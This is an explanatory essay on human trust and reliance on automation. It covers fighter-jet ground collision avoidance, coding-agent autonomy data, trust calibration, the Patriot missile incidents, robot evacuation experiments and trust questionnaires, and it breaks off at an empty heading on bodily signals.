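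The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, predicts an aircraft's path over a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. Pilots can switch it off, so its value depends on whether they accept it. According to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2017), a set of slides by military researchers, the pilot community at first put up "fierce resistance". In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues report from interviews that some in the Air Force believed ground collisions weeded out weak pilots.

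The designers treated unnecessary interventions as a central problem. Test pilots flew toward terrain, pulled up when they felt uncomfortable and rated their anxiety. Most did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds to the last moment when they could still recover. Koltai and colleagues say the system acts at 1.5 seconds, while Air & Space Forces Magazine says 0.25 to 0.8 seconds. Either way, the system was meant to wait until a pilot would already have pulled up.

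For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it gave no false alarms. They also valued its reliability in tests, a recovery manoeuvre that matched their own training, and two arrow-shaped marks on the display, called chevrons, that move towards each other as the aircraft nears the ground. Because the chevrons show how much margin remains, the researchers worried that pilots might use them to fly lower and more aggressively. Pilots told Koltai and colleagues that respect for the engineers who built the system had increased their trust in it before they flew with it.

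Test pilots know a system unusually well, so pilots in ordinary squadrons may not share their trust. Researchers therefore surveyed and interviewed operational F-16 pilots from 2015 to 2018. Lyons (2021) summarises the results in *Trust Research in AFRL*.

| Year of study | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Level of trust | Pilots who had experienced an activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
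| Second | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| Third | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, early errors caused uncertainty, and some units flew with it switched off. Trust at that stage was related to the perfect automation schema, among other things. The interviews were somewhat more positive. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reported that first-year pilots generally trusted the system appropriately, kept a healthy scepticism and attributed its faults to hardware problems. That attribution is process information in Lee and See's sense, and pilots who make it can keep trusting the software that controls when the aircraft pulls up.

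By the third year, all the pilots trusted the system, although about two thirds had never experienced an activation. Most must therefore have formed their trust in other ways. The slides point to stories of pilots the system had saved, and especially to a cockpit video of an unconscious student whose aircraft recovered by itself. Pilots also practised triggering a similar recovery by hand, so they knew how the manoeuvre felt. The reliance loop alone would not predict that pilots could come to trust a system they had hardly seen act.

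The rescue stories were true. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft, at a time when more than 600 F-16s carried it, and AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. But pilots whom the system fails to save are unlikely to survive to answer a survey, and videos of crashes are less popular than videos of rescues. An authority would learn more from recordings of all activations and crashes than from pilots' opinions of the rescues they had heard about.

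The rise in trust also has more than one cause. The number of survey responses fell by almost half, and the slides don't show whether the same pilots answered each year. The researchers also passed their findings to engineers, who used them to improve the system, so pilots' complaints helped make it better whether or not their trust was a good measure of its quality. In the second year, for example, pilots grew more concerned about a new kind of unnecessary intervention, and by the third year a fix was on its way.

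### Experienced users of AI agents

Software agents leave detailed records of how people supervise them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, draws partly on data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Because Anthropic runs the product, it can follow a user's work across sessions. By default, users must approve each action, but they can let the agent proceed without asking.

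According to the summary in jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, new users allowed this in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for users with about ten sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase in interruptions, which is small at four percentage points, although the rate almost doubled.

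More freedom and more interruptions can be consistent even if both are measures of trust. A user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing the next one, so she seldom has to interrupt, whereas a user who lets it run has to step in when something looks wrong. The figures fit a shift in supervision from checking each step to watching for trouble. They do not show whether users interrupted at the right moments, which a certifying authority would most want to know.

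Anthropic's text, as reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), says the gradual shift suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but that some users may instead be adjusting the default settings to their preferences as they get to know the product. Selection could also explain part of the pattern. People who distrusted the agent after a few bad sessions probably stopped using it, so few of them would reach 750 sessions. The average could rise even if no individual user changed her behaviour.

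Changes to the product can also alter how often people intervene. Cursor's *Auto-review* describes a mode of the coding tool in which a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky, checks the actions that other safeguards don't cover. The classifier blocks about 4 percent of the actions it checks, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue without asking the user. Only about 7 percent of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. A drop in approvals in such a product could mean that users trust the agent more, or just that the software asks them less often. Users who see fewer requests also see fewer of the agent's questionable decisions, so they have less evidence for judging whether it deserves their trust.

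## Calibrated trust and blind reliance

Operators can come to trust a system more than its performance justifies, or continue to distrust it after engineers have fixed every fault. Lee and See illustrate these errors using two terms from a 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley, misuse and disuse. Misuse occurs when people rely on automation inappropriately because they have unwittingly violated an assumption on which it depends. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse occurs when people reject automation that could have helped them, as operators in some paper mills did with automated controllers.

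### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches the automation's capability. An operator whose trust exceeds that capability overtrusts the system and may misuse it, while one whose trust falls short may leave a useful system switched off.

An operator's trust can be right overall but wrong in the details, so Lee and See add two properties. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose three drones succeed on 60, 80 and 99 percent of their flights, and an operator rates her trust in them at 80, 82 and 85 out of 100. She ranks them correctly, but her resolution is poor because her scores barely differ. Specificity is how much a person's trust depends on the part of the system or the moment in question. An operator with high functional specificity may trust a drone to navigate but not to land. An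 operator with high temporal specificity trusts the drone less when gusts make it less capable, and her trust recovers when the wind drops.

Blind reliance is reliance that does not change when the system's reliability or the available warnings change. Knee and Schryver used the phrase earlier to mean that an operator accepts a machine's actions without questioning them (cited in Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024, *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*). They thought this could develop when a machine performs consistently well at a task its operator does not fully understand. The first definition is easier to test because it describes behaviour. An experimenter can change the system's reliability or warnings and see whether the operator's reliance changes.

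Most discussion of calibration is less precise than the word suggests, because it is hard to say when trust matches capability. A trust score of five out of seven can't be compared directly with a success rate of 92 percent, since the two numbers measure different things. In *Quantifying Calibration*, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) planned an online game in which players hand over part of a sorting task to a robot that can sort 20, 50 or 80 percent of the pieces in time. They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet compared trust, reliance and capability on scales with a true zero and equal steps.

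### A detector that fails in fog

A drone carries a detector that judges whether a landing site is free of people. The detector is right 98 percent of the time in clear weather and 70 percent of the time in fog, and 80 percent of flights are in clear weather. The operator, judging from the camera picture without the detector, is right 85 percent of the time in either weather. In this simplified example, she either follows the detector or ignores it.

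If she always follows the detector, she is right in 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 70 = 92.4 percent of flights. If she follows it only in clear weather, she is right in 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 85 = 95.4 percent.

| The operator follows the detector | Right in clear weather | Right in fog | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 98% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Only in clear weather | 98% | 85% | 95.4% |
| Never | 85% | 85% | 85.0% |

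Now suppose she believes that the detector is right "about 92 percent" of the time and applies this belief everywhere. On average she is almost perfectly calibrated. But because 92 percent is higher than her own 85 percent, she follows the detector in fog too, where it makes twice as many errors as she would. Over a thousand flights, this leads to 30 avoidable errors. Her trust lacks temporal specificity, and a survey of her overall opinion of the detector would not reveal this.

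Better resolution helps only if it is enough to change when the operator relies on the detector. If she believes that the detector is right 93 percent of the time in clear weather and 90 percent in fog, she has noticed that fog is a problem, but she still follows the detector in fog because she believes it is more accurate than she is. Another operator might believe 90 percent in clear weather and 60 percent in fog. Both of his figures are about ten points too low, yet he relies on the detector exactly when he should. Good reliance requires only that operators judge correctly whether the detector is more accurate than they are in each condition. Calibration makes good reliance more likely, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

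The right decision also depends on the operator. If her accuracy in fog were 65 percent, she should follow the detector there, even though it performs poorly. She must also recognise fog. If she mistakes one in ten clear flights for foggy ones and ignores the detector on them, her overall accuracy drops from 95.4 to about 94.4 percent. If she did this on more than about 29 percent of clear flights, she would be more accurate if she always followed the detector.

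Researchers disagree about whether calibration is a matter of belief or behaviour. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 papers and found "calibrated trust", "appropriate reliance" and "warranted trust" among the most common terms for what people often treat as one idea. One paper defines appropriate trust as the share of tasks on which people follow a correct prediction or reject an incorrect one, which is in effect the accuracy of their final decisions. By that definition, someone who always follows a machine that is right 99 percent of the time scores 99 percent without exercising any judgement, so the score mostly reflects the machine's accuracy.

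*Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) gives a stricter definition. Under it, a user's trust is calibrated in a given scenario when it matches the system's trustworthiness there, and trust in the system as a whole is calibrated only if this holds for all users and scenarios. The operator who believes "about 92 percent" everywhere fails this test because that belief is wrong in fog. A squadron in which half the pilots trust a system too much and half too little also fails, even if their average trust is perfect. Few real systems could meet this definition, but it does prevent opposite errors from being averaged away.

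### The right level for the wrong reason

An operator may have the right level of trust in a system by luck. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore ask what caused the trust. In their account, a person always trusts a system to do something specific, which they call a contract, such as "this detector will tell me if someone is on the landing site". The system is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can fulfil it. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness caused it, and unwarranted otherwise. If trust is warranted, changing the system's capability could in principle change the trust.

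Their example of a user who trusts an AI model because it has an attractive interface resembles the operator who trusted a survey drone because of its calm voice. A well-funded developer can afford both a good interface and a good model, so the user's trust may usually be right. It is still unwarranted, because the user would trust the model just as much if it got worse and the interface stayed the same.

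This causal definition suggests a test:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Make the system better or worse without changing anything else.
3. Measure their trust again.

The more an operator's trust changes when a system's reliability changes, the more of that trust is warranted. Experimenters could test this on the landing detector in a simulator by lowering its accuracy in clear weather from 98 to 75 percent. An operator who trusted the detector because of its record should lose confidence over the next few dozen flights, while one who trusted it because of its brand would not.

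Mehrotra and colleagues point out that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. The reverse is also possible, since someone's trust might rise and fall with a system's performance and still always be 20 points too high. An authority would therefore need to check the level of trust as well as its cause. The definition of warranted trust is also weak if it only requires that some change in capability would affect trust, because almost everyone would lose faith in a drone that crashed on every flight. The size of the change needed to shift an operator's trust is more informative.

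Warranted trust need not give an authority any new information either. Jacovi and colleagues accept that a person can gain warranted trust by proxy from an expert who has examined the system. So operators who trust a drone because of its certificate can have warranted trust, as long as the authority would have refused to certify a worse drone. But an authority that took their trust as evidence would largely be relying on its own opinion, as with the crew of the 737 MAX.

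### When constant reliance is right

Suppose engineers improve the landing detector so that it is right 90 percent of the time in fog. The operator, who is right 85 percent of the time in fog, is now less accurate than the detector in every kind of weather. Always following the detector gives the correct result on 96.4 percent of flights, compared with 95.4 percent when the operator takes over in fog, so intervening adds about ten errors per thousand flights. Constant reliance is now correct, and an authority that always treated it as a warning sign would penalise the operators who used the detector best.

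Two operators now leave identical logs, though one has compared the detector's record with her own and the other has never thought about it. If the detector got worse, the first would start to intervene and the second would carry on. Blind reliance is partly a matter of what someone would do in other circumstances, so an authority cannot detect it from a log in which those circumstances never arose. Someone has to vary the system's reliability or issue a warning, then observe whether the operator's behavior changes.

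An operator who rightly follows the detector every time catches none of its errors, so the authority should not count her as a backstop in the safety claim. She might still help if she can recognise particular errors, such as a failure to detect a person in a white coat on snow, even though she is less accurate than the detector on average. The claim that she can catch those errors would need its own evidence.

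### Rare disasters and the Patriot missile

Average accuracy weights all errors equally. Suppose the operator errs on 15 percent of flights, always by rejecting a safe landing site and causing a delay. The detector errs on only 2 percent of flights, but one in a hundred of its errors lands the drone on a person, and the rest cause delays. In 10,000 flights, the operator causes 1,500 delays, whereas the detector causes 198 delays and 2 collisions. Relying on the detector is therefore worse if one collision is worse than 651 delays, which it surely is. An operator who correctly believes that the detector is right 98 percent of the time still needs to know how harmful its errors are to decide whether to rely on it.

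Her experience probably won't correct her, because there is about a 90 percent chance that she never sees a collision in 500 flights. Jacovi and colleagues would treat "usually right" and "never lands on a person" as separate contracts, and a good record on the first is weak evidence for the second.

The Patriot, a US air defence missile system with semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, showed the danger of blind reliance in 2003. According to Razin and Alexander, the US Army knew that the autonomous mode had problems with aircraft, but considered it suitable for defence against missiles under human oversight. During the Gulf War of 1991, the system reportedly succeeded against most of the ballistic missiles it engaged, though 28 American soldiers died in a barracks in Saudi Arabia when it failed to engage one. There were also reports of repeated close calls with friendly aircraft, and an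 unpublished report predicted trouble. The Army and its main contractor nevertheless praised the system's success.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot system intercepted all nine of the ballistic missiles it engaged. It also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18C, killing three airmen. Razin and Alexander write that the operators had the time and ability to see from the tracks on their screens that these aircraft were not missiles. They could have halted each engagement before launch or destroyed the interceptors in flight, but did neither because their training had taught them to trust the system and not to question it when it reported something unusual.

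Earlier tests could not have prepared them for these cases. The Army had run a few intercept tests against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft, and hundreds of simulated flights. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties in the war, many with features that had not appeared in any test. Two wrong shots in, say, 20,000 sorties is an error rate of only one in 10,000. But if the nine missiles and the two aircraft were the only targets engaged, two of the eleven targets, or 18 percent, were friendly. An operator deciding whether to allow an engagement needed the second figure, and would not have known it from a general impression that the system was highly accurate.

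A survey of Patriot crews just before the war would probably have found high trust, based on the system's reputation against missiles. That trust lacked functional specificity, because destroying a missile and telling a missile from a friendly jet are separate functions. Overtrust was only one cause. Razin and Alexander report many contributing factors in both incidents and say that the absence of any one would have prevented the deaths.

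### Systems that change overnight

Liebherr and colleagues point out that trustworthiness changes during a system's life, as engineers repair it and its sensors age. Software updates can change it much faster. Suppose an overnight update makes the original landing detector right 95 percent of the time in fog but only 80 percent in clear weather. Before the update, an operator who relied on it only in clear weather was right on 95.4 percent of flights. After the update, the same habit makes her right on 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 85 = 81 percent, which is worse than ignoring the detector altogether. Her trust had been calibrated, and the update made it miscalibrated even though she still relied on the detector in the same way.

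If she finds out after each landing whether the detector was right, she can notice the decline fairly soon. In ten clear flights, the updated detector has about a 62 percent chance of making two or more errors, compared with less than 2 percent for the old version. The improvement in fog is harder to notice, because she ignores the detector there and has no reason to check its answers. If the update had raised the rate of a very rare error, she might never notice.

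Evidence about operators' trust applies only to the version of the system they have used. If surveyed the morning after an update, operators would be describing their memory of the old version, and even an accurate memory would be a poor guide to the new one. Repeating the survey after a few hundred flights helps with common errors. For rare errors, the certification authority needs engineering analysis to establish what the update changed.

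### Complacency and automation bias

An operator may know how well a machine performs and still fail to act on that knowledge. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews two ways this happens and explains both in terms of attention. Complacency means monitoring an automated task too little to notice when it goes wrong. It appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Automation bias is a tendency to defer to an automated system when other information contradicts it. It can lead to errors of omission, in which the operator misses a problem because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, in which the operator follows the system's bad advice.

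Complacency can start as a sensible allocation of effort. If a machine makes one error in 10,000 decisions and each decision takes five seconds to check, an operator who checks them all will find about one error in every 14 hours of checking. Her other tasks produce results much sooner. So she checks less often, finds nothing wrong, and checks even less. When an error does occur, she is reading a map. A warning light might alert her in time, but only if the machine can detect its own failure.

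Automation bias also saves effort. Weighing the detector's answer against the camera picture takes longer than accepting it, and the answer is usually right. In the fog example, an operator might know both of the detector's success rates, and so have perfectly calibrated trust, but still wrongly follow it in fog because a radio call came in as she was about to look at the camera picture.

People who readily trust automation don't always monitor it poorly. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency towards complacency. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4 percent of its failures, while those with low scores detected 18.7 percent. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do,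 but they say this explanation needs more research. An authority that screened out trusting operators could be left with operators who detect fewer failures.

More automation can also make people worse at taking over. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. They divided the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They ranked a system higher if it did more of a given stage or also covered later stages. They calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1, between the degree of automation and how well people did.

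More automation went with better performance while the automation worked, with an average correlation of +0.51. In the nine experiments that also measured how people performed by hand after the automation broke down, more automation went with worse performance, with an average correlation of −0.34. The correlation after a breakdown reached −0.90 in experiments that compared systems that only analyse information with systems that also choose the action, but that figure appears to rest on only two experiments. People's awareness of the situation also tended to fall as automation increased, with a correlation of −0.29, though four of the eleven experiments that measured it found no effect and two found the opposite.

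An authority certifying a more capable system therefore cannot assume that operators will catch errors at the rate measured with a less capable one. The meta-analysis does not show that excessive trust caused the losses. Even with calibrated trust, someone who no longer chooses the actions may lose track of events or get out of practice. The meta-analysis used only ranks and statistical significance, so it could not measure the size of the losses. The participants were students in all but four of the experiments, and none of the experiments trained people beforehand by exposing them to automation failures.

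Later work has questioned how widely such findings apply. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use experimental data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They argue that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should build up principles by observing the complex systems themselves. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied to similar criticism from David Kaber by defending, with refinements, the trade-off between routine performance and performance after failure. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the findings on partly automated cars as mixed. The trade-off is a good reason to test how operators take over a particular system, but an authority can't use it to predict the test's results.

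### Following a robot during a fire alarm

One well-known experiment seemed to find blind reliance in people who had just watched a machine fail. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) studied evacuation in a real building, whereas *Timing is Key* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner) had used a virtual office. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the experimenters asked 42 volunteers, mostly college students, to follow a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they completed a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. Once the door was closed, artificial smoke filled the hallway the volunteers had entered through and set off a smoke alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing to an exit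 at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had used to come in.

According to *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the experimenters, the robot in the main experiment led 13 people efficiently to the conference room and took another 13 by a roundabout route. All 26 followed it in the emergency. The experimenters had expected the roundabout route to discourage people from following, so they tried harder to discourage another 16 people, in three small groups. In some cases the robot stopped moving on the way to the room and an experimenter said that it had broken down. In others, during the emergency, it pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

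Robinette told Watry (2016), in *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?*, that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot's instructions, 2 waited beside it for further instructions and 3 left by the marked exit. Since all 26 in the main experiment followed it, 11 of the other 16 must have done so too. Only errors during the emergency led people to question the robot's directions, and some followed it even then.

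These results fit part of the definition of blind reliance, because the robot's earlier performance made no visible difference. But people responded to errors they saw during the emergency, so their reliance was not completely blind. The sample is also small, so the experiment cannot rule out a sizeable minority who would refuse to follow a robot after a roundabout tour. If one person in five would refuse, a group of 13 would still all follow it about 5 percent of the time.

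It is less clear that following the robot was a mistake. The smoke was in the hallway that led back to the marked exit, so another way out might have seemed reasonable whoever suggested it. Only the robot that pointed to the dark room gave plainly bad advice, and only six people were in that group. *Overtrust in the Robotic Age* (Wagner, Borenstein and Howard, 2018) reports that most participants said afterwards that they had followed the robot because they believed it knew more than they did, or that nobody could or would program it to lead people astray. Those answers suggest overtrust. But Wagner's slides report that participants rated the emergency low on realism and that few noticed the exit sign. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other possible explanations the experimenters raised, including that people were being polite or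 thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment.

The same team had found much lower reliance in simulation. Georgia Tech Research Institute reports that people in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes earlier, whereas everyone in the main experiment in the real building followed it. People, tasks and surroundings all differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of realism. The difference is still a reason not to use a reliance rate from a simulator in a safety claim about a real emergency.

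Wagner, Borenstein and Howard describe a study by Booth and colleagues that separates reliance from belief more clearly. A robot waited at the locked door of a student dormitory and asked people to let it in. Groups let it in about 70 percent of the time, and individuals did so about 80 percent of the time when it was carrying food. Fifteen people suspected that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. Wagner and his co-authors define overtrust as underestimating the chance of a failure, the harm it would do, or both. The 13 may have thought a bomb extremely unlikely, or they may have found it awkward to refuse. Their actions alone don't show which, and a survey asking whether they had considered the danger would have made them look more careful than they were.

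### Too little reliance

An operator who never relies on the original landing detector loses 10.4 percentage points of accuracy compared with the best policy, while one who always relies on it loses 3. The comparison would be different for a worse detector or one with catastrophic errors, but over-reliance is not inherently worse than under-reliance.

In a navigation task, Robinette found that trust fell significantly after a single robot failure, so the behaviour of the 13 people who followed the roundabout guide is less likely to be a general rule. In research that Liebherr and colleagues describe, false alarms reduced trust more than missed events did. An operator who has had a month of false alarms from a sensor may therefore trust it less than it deserves, even if it has never missed an event.

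Not knowing how reliable a system is can have the same effect. Mehrotra and colleagues mention a 2008 study of an aid that helped people identify targets in combat. Participants who didn't know the aid's reliability trusted it and relied on it less than those who did. Their caution was understandable, but they benefited less from the aid as a result.

Operators can also underuse a system without switching it off. Liebherr and colleagues note that people who distrust an AI system may micromanage it, which adds to their own workload and defeats the purpose of the automation. These operators would look vigilant in a record of interventions. To find out whether the interventions were justified, an authority would have to compare each one with what the system would have done without it.

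Disuse is harder to document than misuse. When a ship runs aground because its crew trusted a faulty navigation system, investigators can recover the system and establish what it did. When an operator works by hand and makes an error that the system would have prevented had it been on, investigators have to reconstruct what it would have done, and they may not think to do so. Accident reports are therefore likely to contain more examples of excessive trust than of insufficient trust, whichever is more common.

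## Measuring operator trust and reliance

Researchers measure trust and reliance by asking operators, observing their behaviour, and recording signals from their bodies. Asking is the most common method. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89 percent of publications measuring trust in AI use questionnaires. Questionnaires ask about trust directly, but they capture only what operators are aware of and willing to report. Behaviour matters more for safety, but it is an imperfect measure of trust because operators sometimes use systems they distrust. Instruments can record bodily signals without interrupting operators' work, but stress and effort also affect these signals.

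### The scale of Jian and colleagues

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed the most widely used trust questionnaire from a list of words in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998; journal version 2000). Seven graduate students of linguistics or English first helped them narrow the list to 96 words. Another 120 students rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Finally, 30 students compared the 30 most strongly related words in pairs, and ten of these students did so with automated systems in mind. The researchers used those ten students' answers to group the words into clusters, then wrote a statement for each cluster. For example, the cluster that included "reliability", "honesty", "friendship" and "love" became "The system is reliable". Nobody in these studies operated a machine, and the researchers said that the scale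 still needed validation.

Operators rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven include "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system". The more strongly the students linked a word to trust, the less they linked it to distrust, with a correlation of about −0.95. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension, so many researchers reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12. But the correlation compares the meanings of words such as "deception" and "reliability", not operators' ratings of a machine, so an operator could still both trust and distrust the same machine.

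Later factor analyses, which look for groups of answers that rise and fall together, support two dimensions. *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) found separate trust and distrust factors in 503 completed questionnaires from 91 people who had worked with simulated autonomous vehicles. It describes a 2008 study by Spain and colleagues with the same result in 60 students who used an automated aid. Scharowski and colleagues also found two factors among 1,485 people who had watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems at work.

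A single average can hide this difference. An operator who marks 4 on every statement scores 4.0, while one who marks 6 on every statement scores 4.3, because her five distrust ratings count as 2s after reversal. An authority would want to know that the second operator may think the drone nearly always works and also fear what it will do when it fails.

The scale responds to the quality of a system. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports two studies in which 540 people read short descriptions of AI applications, such as a self-driving car, and gave much higher scores to those described as performing well or acting with integrity. The paper also presents a three-item version of the scale for repeated use during a task.

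Some of the score may have little to do with the system. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that the scale skews answers towards positive ratings, and counted at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered. Wright and colleagues found that the last statement, "I am familiar with the system", fitted poorly with the others. An operator can become familiar with a bad system, and if her rating of that statement rises from 1 to 7, her average rises by half a point.

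### The Trust of Automated Systems Test

Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses developed a shorter questionnaire, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), for US defence testing. Users also rate its nine items from 1 to 7. Four items concern understanding, such as "I understand the system's limitations", and five concern performance, such as "The system performs the way it should" and "I am rarely surprised by how the system responds". In a validation study published in 2020, Wojton, Porter and colleagues found these two factors in both a military-affiliated and a civilian sample. TOAST scores also predicted scores on theoretically related measures.

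None of the nine items contains the word "trust", so TOAST mostly measures beliefs that could support trust. The understanding items also depend on operators' opinions of their own knowledge. An operator with a mistaken idea of when a drone will abort a landing can sincerely rate her understanding a 7. Testers could check that rating by asking her to predict what the drone will do in ten situations.

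Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, tested TOAST with 294 people recruited online. The participants sorted pictures of full cartridges and empty casings, either by hand or with an aid called Helper that was right 90 or 60 percent of the time. At first they could overrule Helper on each item. Over this phase, TOAST scores fell among those with the less accurate Helper and did not change significantly among those with the more accurate one. Participants then had to either let Helper sort each set of four items or sort all four themselves. Scores fell in both groups, although Helper's accuracy had not changed. Porter and Fealing suggest that participants may have disliked being unable to change their minds after each item, or may have revised their view of Helper after watching it in this phase.

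### Why scores are hard to compare

Razin and Alexander report that researchers have proposed more than 60 trust questionnaires for automation, robots and computers, and that their proven quality varies widely. Some are easy to confuse by name. Researchers often call Jian and colleagues' questionnaire the Trust in Automation scale, but HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) describes a different questionnaire with 19 items, including "The developers are trustworthy" and "I already know similar systems". A new operator whose drone works very well but hasn't been explained to them might score high on Jian and colleagues' scale and low on TOAST's understanding items. Converting both scores to a common unit would not make them comparable, because the questionnaires measure different things.

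Two studies that use the same questionnaire may still not be comparable. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify the original wording, usually without checking whether the new version still works. Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, add that without a model linking trust to risk and performance, nobody can say what a score of 5 means or how it differs from a 6. They ask how one could compare the same score for a self-driving car in two scenarios, one ending in a delay and the other in a passenger's death.

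Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 papers on attempts to calibrate trust. The most common method in these papers was to check only whether people rated a reliable system higher than an unreliable one. Operators could pass this check while trusting both systems too much.

Testers can also ask about trust in a specific situation. *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* reports one validation study in which people gave different ratings after a video of a near failure than after videos without one. This situational trust was separable from their general trust in automation. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) recommend measuring trust for each task and condition, because operators often answer "It depends" when asked whether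 they trust a system.

### Good and bad reliance

Takeovers, overrides and agreement with advice are informative only if testers also know what the correct action was, because an override may prevent an accident or cause one. Monitoring is harder to interpret, because an operator can look at a display without noticing that anything is wrong. Testers must also let operators decline to use the system. Porter and colleagues note that military tests usually require participants to use the equipment, which hides whether they would have chosen to. In the field, people leave equipment behind, switch it off or ignore it, even when official plans require its use.

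Suppose an operator uses the original landing detector, which is right in 98 percent of landings in clear weather and 70 percent in fog. She completes 400 test landings in clear weather and 100 in fog, and after each one the testers check whether the detector was right.

| | She followed the detector | She rejected its advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector was right | 416 | 46 | 462 |
| Detector was wrong | 22 | 16 | 38 |

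She followed wrong advice in 22 of 38 cases, or about 58 percent, and rejected right advice in 46 of 462, or about 10 percent. Because she followed right advice more often, about 90 percent of the time, she has some ability to recognise errors. If her decisions were unrelated to the detector's accuracy, she would follow right and wrong advice at about the same rate. Her overall agreement rate of 87.6 percent does not show this difference. Because the detector made only 38 errors, the estimate is imprecise, and her true rate of following wrong advice could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 72 percent.

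She made the right decision on 416 + 16 = 432 landings, or 86.4 percent. The detector alone would have been right on 462. She corrected 16 of its errors but introduced 46 of her own, because the detector's advice was right so much more often than wrong that rejecting even a small share of the right advice added more errors than she corrected.

A decision-theoretic benchmark compares the team's performance with the best achievable using the same information. For this operator, who is right on 85 percent of landings without the detector, the best rule is still to follow the detector in clear weather and her own judgement in fog. She would then be right on 392 landings in clear weather and 85 in fog, a total of 477, which is 45 more than she got right. Testers should work out the best rule from separate landings, because a rule fitted to these 500 would partly reflect chance patterns. *A Decision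 Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes losses caused by relying too much or too little overall from losses caused by relying in the wrong cases.

Wischnewski and colleagues found only 18 papers that measured how far people's reliance departed from an ideal. In one, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in images and could delegate images to an automated aid. The experimenters used the aid's reliability and the rewards for speed and accuracy to calculate how many images people should delegate. Delegating 18 images counted as too much trust and delegating 10 as too little. But a participant might delegate 18 to save effort, so the number delegated measures her reliance on the aid and doesn't show whether she trusts it.

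### Signals from the body

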